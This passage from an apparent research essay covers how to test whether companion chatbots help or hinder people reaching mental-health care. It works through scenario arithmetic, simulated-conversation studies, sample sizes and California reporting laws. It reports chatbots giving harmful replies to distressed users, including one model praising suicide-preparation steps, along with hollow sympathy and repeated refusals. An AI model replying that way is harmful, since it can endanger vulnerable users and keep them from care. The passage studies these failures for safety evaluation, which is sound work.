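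Length causes a different error, because a scenario has room for perhaps six replies and a real relationship has thousands. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's replies would put a user off seeking help, and that each reply is independent of the rest. The chance of at least one such reply in n replies is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad reply is about 6% over the six replies in the story and 87% over 200 replies, which some users would reach in a week. A writer who tests a few messages and sees only good replies could honestly describe the chatbot as safe, even though most users would have a different experience. Replies in one conversation affect each other, so the true figures could be higher or lower. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations than in short ones, which suggests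 that short tests underestimate some risks.

Business decisions can also change the story, even when they are smaller than Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for users under 18. Riya's free messages might run out just after she types her most important sentence. The company might move memory to a paid plan, so that the chatbot asks Colin about Friday only if he subscribes. A scenario should therefore state its date and the version, plan and settings it describes.

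### The same referral in different places

Two people can get the same referral from a chatbot and only one of them reach care, because the outcome also depends on the service. *Interventions to improve mental health help-seeking attitudes, intentions and behaviors* lists a lack of services, too little public funding and high costs to patients among the barriers to care, alongside stigma and distrust. A story about a chatbot usually focuses on the user's reluctance, since that is the part a conversation can affect.

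If a clinic is already full, a companion chatbot can persuade more people to apply without increasing the number who are seen. For example, a hypothetical clinic sees 50 new patients a month, receives 50 applications a month and has 100 people waiting, so the wait is two months (100 divided by 50). A chatbot then persuades five more people a month to apply. If nobody gives up, after a year there are 160 people on the list and the wait is 3.2 months. The chatbot has led 60 more people to apply, but the clinic still sees 50 a month. In practice, some people will give up, and the list will stop growing once five do so each month. They may not be the people the chatbot persuaded.

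When the clinic is full, Colin's cancellation can also affect another patient, and a writer who follows only Colin will miss this. If the receptionist can offer his place to the next person, that person gets care sooner, and whether the cancellation does harm or good depends on which of them needed the place more. But Colin cancels his Friday appointment on Wednesday night, which leaves one working day to fill it.

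Cost can stop a referral just as effectively, for example if the service charges a fee that Teresa, the night cleaner, can't pay. But she might not go even if it were free. The same review notes that providing more mental-health services does not by itself guarantee that more people use them, and Teresa would still need her own telephone and an hour when she is awake.

Local rules are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the app. California allows people aged 12 and over to consent to outpatient counselling in many circumstances, so Riya could go without telling her mother. In a state that requires a parent's consent, she would need to have the conversation she has been avoiding before she could act on the same card. American therapists also generally need a licence in the state where the patient is, so the telephone clinic that could have taken Teresa might have to refuse her if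 she lives across the state line. A team has to ask the service who can come, what it costs and how long they wait, because improving the dialogue won't correct these errors. It also has to ask again before using the scenario a year later.

### When a failed forecast is still useful

Many people who write design fiction would answer that they never meant to predict anything, and that a story can be useful even if nothing in it comes true. Colin's story might lead a counselling service to check its cancellations for the first time and discover that most people cancel because they can't get time off work. The service could then start offering evening appointments, even though the forecast about the chatbot was wrong. Whether a story was meant as a prediction matters mainly when a study ends in a recommendation.

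This is a good reply, but it is a causal claim and needs evidence like any other. Almost any story can be said to have "started a conversation". Rahwan and colleagues believe that experiments on self-driving cars, including some of their own, informed policy recommendations and later laws. But they admit that such influence is hard to trace, because technology companies, and sometimes policymakers, don't reveal how they use behavioural research. They also accept that nobody can say whether earlier studies of public opinion would have changed what happened with genetically modified food.

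For a companion chatbot, the simplest evidence that a story influenced decisions is a dated record. Before the session, the service or company writes down what it already plans to check or change. Afterwards, it records what it added, who decided and which part of the story prompted the decision. If the designers had already planned to reword Riya's card, that change can't be attributed to the story. The team should keep the same record for stories that led to nothing, or the one success will look more typical than it is.

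A stronger test could give some design teams an hour with the scenario and others an hour with the walkthrough record and a receptionist. People who don't know which team produced which change would then judge whether the changes were worth making. The teams with the receptionist might produce better changes. The scenario could still be useful in that case, but the time spent writing it would be hard to justify.

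The hardest case is a story that people credit with preventing the harm it describes. Suppose the service removes the cancellation link and few people cancel after a chat. The warning may have worked, or there may never have been a problem. Comparing the service with similar ones that kept the link can help tell which. If their patients don't cancel after chats either, the story prevented nothing. The service should also count missed appointments, because a patient who can no longer cancel with one tap may not turn up, leaving a place that nobody else can use.

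## Turning a scenario into a test that could refute it

A flexible story can be made to fit almost any result. If Riya closes the crisis card and never rings anyone, the team can say the card discouraged her from asking for help, and if she goes to the school counsellor a month later, it can say the card gave her the idea. To learn whether either explanation is true of real users, the team has to say, before it collects any data, what result would lead it to abandon the story.

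### From a story to a causal chain

Knox and colleagues offer a model for the first step. They take a trait of AI companions, such as the lack of any natural end to the relationship, and illustrate it with a short narrative. In one narrative, a Replika user worries about what will happen to the companion once the user is gone. They draw arrows back from the trait to possible causes, such as commercial incentives, and forward to harms, such as reduced autonomy. Each arrow is a testable hypothesis. Their eleven kinds of harm don't include delayed or missed care, so a team studying access has to add it.

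The arrows in these diagrams never form a loop, because the diagrams mostly leave out feedback. Feedback matters for access to care, since someone who gets no help may feel worse and so talk to the chatbot more. The team can include this effect without creating a loop by giving each box a date, so that Riya's distress in March and her distress in April are separate boxes.

The version in which Riya hides her distress has four links:

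1. Riya types that she can't see the point of anything.
2. The app shows her a crisis card.
3. She thinks she has said something wrong and stops mentioning how she feels.
4. She contacts no service in the next three months, although she would have done so without the chatbot.

The team should test the link that matters most and is least known. Here that is the last link, whether going quiet in the app keeps Riya from seeing a counsellor. The story's conclusion depends on it, and nobody has measured it. Whether the card appears also matters a great deal, but the team can check that in an afternoon. It is also unknown whether the card makes Riya secretive, but little is lost if she goes quiet in the app and still sees a counsellor.

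A testable version of that link could read: "Among people aged 18 to 20 who have felt low for at least two weeks and are not in care, fewer will contact a mental-health service within three months if we give them a companion chatbot than if we give them word games." This specifies the users, the comparator, the outcome and the time window. The age range excludes Riya, who is 17, but it fits the app's treatment of her as a 19-year-old, and adults can consent for themselves.

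The team then states which result would count against the story, for example: "We will drop this claim if the data rule out a fall of two percentage points or more." The lack of a statistically significant difference is not a good enough reason to drop the claim, because a small study will rarely find one whether or not the story is true. The team should file the whole plan in a public registry before the first participant joins.

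### Matching the test to the link

| Question | Test | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the chatbot say? | Scripted or simulated conversations | Replies, and whether the card appears | What a person does next |
| What does the user do at once? | Experiment with a mock or real app | Taps, closed cards, cancelled bookings | Choices made later, or in real need |
| Does the user contact a service? | Random changes to referral messages | Calls and bookings | People without the app |
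| Does the user receive care? | App records linked, with consent, to service records | Appointments attended | Care elsewhere, and people who refuse |

The tests become slower and more expensive further down the table. It makes sense to start at the top, because if the card never appears, it can't stop anyone from speaking up.

With the company's agreement, the team could type Riya's sentence into the app in 300 different wordings. If the card appears every time, the true failure rate for messages like these is probably below 1%, because the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n when there are no failures in n independent tries. The test would not measure whether the card appears when Riya drops a hint in a joke about a television character.

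### Two studies of simulated conversations

Language models can play the user as well as the chatbot, so researchers can test thousands of conversations without exposing anyone in distress to a bad reply. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started with 18 reported cases in which conversations with a chatbot preceded severe harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 wrote five variations of each case for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, which gave 2,160 scenarios. It also wrote the user's messages, in which the user's state worsened in stages taken from clinical research.

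The researchers sent these messages to four models, including Euryale, which is popular for companion and role-playing apps. This produced 157,054 message-reply pairs. GPT-5-mini then assessed each reply after the opening messages. Overall, it rated 53% of them as making harm less likely, 37% as making it more likely and 10% as doing neither.

| Model | Replies that improve the situation, on average | Replies that worsen it, early distress (stage 1) | Replies that worsen it, late crisis (stage 4) |
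|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.7% | 20.8% | 6.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.2% | 50.9% | 31.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.8% | 41.2% | 25.5% |
| Euryale | 25.8% | 54.9% | 60.5% |

Three of the four models did worse with early, vague distress than with an obvious crisis. In one conversation, a user described setting up automatic bill payments, writing down passwords and leaving documents in a folder for a niece. Gemma praised these steps as practical and brave, although the scenario was about suicide. Riya's first messages would be at least as easy to misread.

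Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also stress that 54.8% of the harmful replies came in the first two stages, but the rates in the table are better evidence. Of the 24 stages across the six conditions, 12 are a first or second stage, so about half of the harmful replies would fall there even if the models did equally badly at every stage.

The judge may also have scored the early replies too harshly. It received a description of the scenario, including the expected bad outcome, but not the earlier conversation. A friendly answer to a child who calls the chatbot a "secret best friend" looks worse alongside a description in which the child becomes dependent on it. No clinicians rated the replies for comparison. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-5-mini may favour OpenAI's models, though this would not explain the large gaps between the other three.

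The study shows how four models, now more than a year old, answered fixed messages without the hidden instructions that a companion app normally adds. It can't show how the replies would affect users, because GPT-5 wrote every user message in advance. The simulated users got worse however good the replies were, and even a perfect reply at stage 1 could not have led one of them to see a doctor.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, simulated users who do respond to the chatbot. They used an existing set of ethically difficult dialogues to build 298 characters, each with a background, an emotional vocabulary and a goal, such as avoiding guilt. Five models talked to every character twice, once with the character just staying in role and once with it also instructed to escalate, from mild confusion through blame and a direct challenge to weary finality. Gemini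 2.5 Flash then checked the resulting 2,980 conversations for breakdowns such as repeated refusals, hollow sympathy or contradictory advice.

Escalation made breakdowns more common in all five models. The share of conversations with at least one breakdown rose from 64.4% to 76.9% for GPT-4o and from 78.9% to 90.9% for Llama 3. Cosmo, the weakest model, was already at 96.3% and had little room to get worse. This suggests that testing a companion chatbot with a calm user may miss failures that would appear with an increasingly upset user.

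The absolute rates are less trustworthy, because even conversations on harmless subjects broke down 84% of the time without escalation. Three people reviewed 100 of the labels, and a majority judged 92 appropriate, but agreement between reviewers was low after correcting for chance (kappa between 0.20 and 0.35).

A larger problem is that a team studying access to care would sometimes count referrals as failures if it borrowed the breakdown rate as its outcome. One type of breakdown is avoiding the question of responsibility, and the example is a chatbot that replies "Please seek medical help" to a user who blames bad pills for their behaviour. That reply dodges the ethical question, but in a study of access it is a referral, and possibly the most useful sentence in the conversation, so the team needs its own labels.

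Deng and colleagues say they did not design the simulator to reproduce real users in full. Its characters mostly want to excuse something they have done, whereas Riya wants company. The Oxford trial of medical advice had already found that simulated conversations did not predict how real people would fare. A simulation can refute a claim about the chatbot, such as that it always offers a crisis number, but it cannot refute a claim about whether Riya calls that number.

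### How realistic does an experiment need to be?

Researchers need participants to study what people do immediately after a reply. Rahwan and colleagues rank ways of simulating a future technology by how closely they resemble it. The second column gives their examples, and the third applies each level to Colin's cancelled appointment.

| Level | Example | Version of Colin's story | What it adds |
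|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | Survey question about the risks of nanotechnology | A page to read | A quick way to collect opinions |
| Visual aid | Pictures of a driverless car's dilemma | Screenshots of the chat and the cancellation link | Everyone sees the same words and buttons |
| Virtual or augmented reality | The same dilemma through a headset | Colin's bedroom at midnight | A sense of being there |
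| Physical simulation of one situation | Taking orders from a robot boss | An hour with a chatbot, then a real text message | An action that researchers can observe |
| Physical simulation of a whole environment | A mock Mars base | Weeks in a mock town with a clinic and a waiting list | Routine, and consequences that build up |

More realism isn't always worth the cost. A headset helps people imagine a car crash, but Colin's chat takes place on a phone, and participants already have phones. A mock app is cheaper, and participants can respond by tapping, as they would in life, instead of stopping to fill in a questionnaire. If a feature doesn't exist yet, such as a companion remembering Friday's appointment, researchers could test it by having a hidden person play the chatbot, a technique known as "Wizard of Oz".

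When the chatbot is already on sale, participants can use the real one. The appointment is harder to make realistic, because most people in a laboratory don't need a counsellor and lose nothing by cancelling a pretend booking. The team could instead use a real appointment with lower stakes, such as a dental check-up that participants are dreading. Half would chat with the companion the evening before and half would play word games, then everyone would get a text message with a cancellation link. The researchers could rebook anyone who cancelled. If the chatbot group cancelled no more often, that would count against the idea that relief leads people to cancel. The result might not apply to counselling, though, because a toothache is different from a divorce and people may cancel a dental appointment for reasons unrelated to relief.

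Greater realism mainly helps participants react as real users would. Rahwan and colleagues point out that it does not help researchers foresee how the technology or society will change. An elaborate set-up may also reveal what the experimenters expect, and participants may then act to meet those expectations.

### Testing contact with a service

A company can test a referral message by showing different versions to users at random. Everyone whose message triggers the card would see the crisis number, and half would also be asked three days later whether they had contacted anyone. This follow-up is worth trying because repeated check-ins helped in the trial of the eating-disorder chatbot. If each version has its own booking link for the local counselling service, the service can count bookings from each without learning who saw which message. It can't count people who found the number elsewhere,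 and it will count a user who books twice as two people unless it checks for duplicates.

That test compares two versions of one app. To find out whether Riya's companion keeps people like her from care, the team needs a group without the companion and far more participants than most people would guess.

Suppose that 10% of comparable people without the chatbot contact a service within three months, and that the chatbot lowers this to 8%. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The test is two-sided because the chatbot could also raise contact, as it does in Ruth's story. The number of people needed in each group is

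n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

- z₁ is 1.96, the standard value for a two-sided 5% test.
- z₂ is 0.84, the standard value for 80% power.
- p₁ is 0.10, the share who contact a service without the chatbot.
- p₂ is 0.08, the share who do so with it.

The arithmetic has three parts:

- (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
- 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.1636
- (0.10 − 0.08)² = 0.0004

So n = 7.84 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 3,200 people per group and 6,400 in all.

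The number of people needed depends most on the size of the effect, because the formula divides by its square. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would take about 430 people per group, while a fall from 10% to 9% would take about 13,500.

A workshop can't show whether the chatbot reduces contact with services. If 20 people split into two groups of ten, the expected number who contact a service is 0.8 in the chatbot group and 1 in the other. Even if the chatbot has this effect, there is only a 39% chance that its group will have fewer contacts, with a 33% chance of a tie and a 28% chance that it will have more. And if the 20 people only discuss Riya's story, they provide opinions about what she would do but no contacts to count.

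Real trials need more participants than this. If the researchers lose track of a fifth of the participants, they have to start with 4,000 per group. People assigned to word games may also download a companion. If a quarter of them do and it affects them in the same way, contact in that group falls to 9.5%, the difference between the groups shrinks to 1.5 points, and the trial needs about 5,600 people per group with complete data.

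With 3,200 people in each group, the team can work out in advance how it would read each result.

| Contacted a service without the chatbot | With the chatbot | 95% confidence interval for the change | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | −3.4 to −0.6 points | The chatbot lowers contact |
| 10% | 9% | −2.4 to +0.4 points | The trial can't tell |
| 10% | 10% | −1.5 to +1.5 points | A fall of 2 points is unlikely, so the team drops the claim |

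Even the last result would leave Riya's story possible, because a chatbot can lead some people to seek care less and others to seek it more, and the two effects can cancel out. The result would refute only the claim that contact falls by two points or more among people like those in the trial. Rahwan and colleagues warn that decision-makers may focus on a number and forget its uncertainty, so the report should give the interval wherever it gives the estimate.

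Contacting a service is also only one step towards receiving care. To find out who received it, the researchers can ask participants for permission to link their app records to the records of local services. An independent organisation would match the two, remove the names and pass the result to the researchers. Riya gave the app a false birth date, so matching by name and date of birth would miss her visit to the clinic and record her as never having gone. If many chatbot users did the same, the chatbot would appear to reduce care when it had only attracted people who give false birth dates. Giving every participant in both groups a study code to take to the service would avoid this, though some would lose the code. The researchers should also ask participants about private therapists, whose records the link may not cover.

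### What companies will have to report

Companies will soon have to report some of this information to California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which is already in force, requires operators of companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from 1 July 2027. Each report must give the number of crisis referral notices the operator issued in the previous calendar year, so the first reports will cover 2026. It must also describe how the operator detects and responds to suicidal thoughts, and how it stops the chatbot from encouraging them. Reports may not contain information that identifies users, and the office must publish the data on its website.

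The number of notices is a poor measure of access to care. The invented figures below show why.

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Notices issued | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| People who saw at least one | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| People who then contacted a service | 50 | 320 |
| People who would have done so anyway | 40 | 300 |
| Added by the notices | 10 | 20 |

Operators have to report only the first row. By that measure, App A appears to do more for its users, although it mostly shows the same people the same card ten times. The second and third rows would need counts of people, and the service would have to supply some of those counts. The fourth row needs a comparator, which no company can get from its own logs. Even the last row counts people who contacted a service, whether or not it treated them.

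Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If an app issues fewer notices in 2027 than in 2026, its users may be in less danger, or more of them may have learned, like Riya, which words to avoid. The company may also have made its detector less sensitive. The companies' descriptions of their procedures may be more useful to a team than the totals, because they are dated, official material that the team can check against the app.

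An earlier draft of the bill would have produced somewhat better data than the final law, which dropped two reporting requirements. According to a California State Assembly analysis, operators would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot brought up the subject itself. The first figure would have let anyone compare notices with detected need.

California has since added a second law, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It leaves the annual reports unchanged and adds duties towards users under 18 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). From July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. By January 2028, an operator that allows children to use its chatbot must test with representative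 groups of children and parents whether they can find and use the safety features, then repeat the test every two years. Independent audits, of which the public will see only summaries, start by January 2029, although companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

None of these duties produces a count of the children who reached care. A usability test could provide useful evidence that Riya can find the helpline button, but it could not show that she would press it on a bad night.

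The law also affects what happens in a scenario. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But under the law's text, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. If the operator learns that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable. A writer who relied on the news report might include an alert to Riya's mother that she would never actually receive.

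Another bill, AB 1988, would have required yearly reports, starting in 2028, on credible expressions of crisis. It stalled in its second chamber, and GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) shows that its author had the final hearing cancelled in June 2026. According to another California State Assembly analysis, the bill would also have required the chatbot to stop talking after such an expression until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. This pause would make a good scenario because nobody knows whether a user in crisis would wait for the moderator or close the app.

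### Running a field test without withholding help

No ethics board should allow a trial that hides a crisis card from half of the users who need it, even though this would be the clearest way to measure the card's effect. Such a trial would also be illegal in California, where SB 243 requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Researchers can randomise only what they offer beyond the card, such as a check-in or a clearer explanation of who can read the messages. In the trial with word games, both groups should get the same list of local services and the same crisis number. This may raise contact with services in both groups and make the chatbot's effect harder to detect, but the team has to accept that.

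Giving people a companion that might keep them from care also needs a justification. The best one is that nobody knows whether it would, and anyone in the trial could easily download a similar app themselves. The reverse design, which asks existing users to give up their companion for three months, would recruit people more like Riya. But it could cause the grief that users have described when a company took their companion away, so it suits only people who already wanted a break.

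Companies often test new wording on users without asking them. That may be acceptable for a button's colour, but a study of whether people get mental-health care needs review by an ethics board and, in most cases, consent. Agreeing to an app's terms of service doesn't amount to consent to link chats with medical records. Participants should be able to join the trial without agreeing to have their records linked, and they need to know who will hold the data, for how long, and what happens if they withdraw. The researchers should collect the dates and length of chats, and the text only if their question depends on it. The company should never receive the linked file, because it has no need to know who visited a clinic.

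People who are hiding distress are likely to refuse consent, and those who consent may be more inclined to visit a clinic because they know researchers will see whether they went. The report should therefore include how many people refused to have their records linked and how they differed from those who agreed.

The team should write down its stopping rules before the trial starts. A monitoring board independent of both the company and the researchers should review the results at fixed points. If it tested the data five times at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 14%, so early tests need a much stricter threshold. The rules should cover success as well as harm, so that if check-ins clearly bring more people to a service, the researchers end the test and offer the check-ins to everyone.

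There will hopefully be too few suicide attempts to analyze statistically, so a clinician on the board should review each one as soon as the team hears of it, without waiting for the count to reach a threshold, and should have the power to pause the trial. Participants also need a phone number that reaches a person at any hour, and the researchers should test it themselves by calling in the middle of the night.

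After three months, some participants will have grown attached to the companion the researchers gave them. The budget should cover continued access for a while, or at least a chance to say goodbye, and someone from the study should call those who still feel low.
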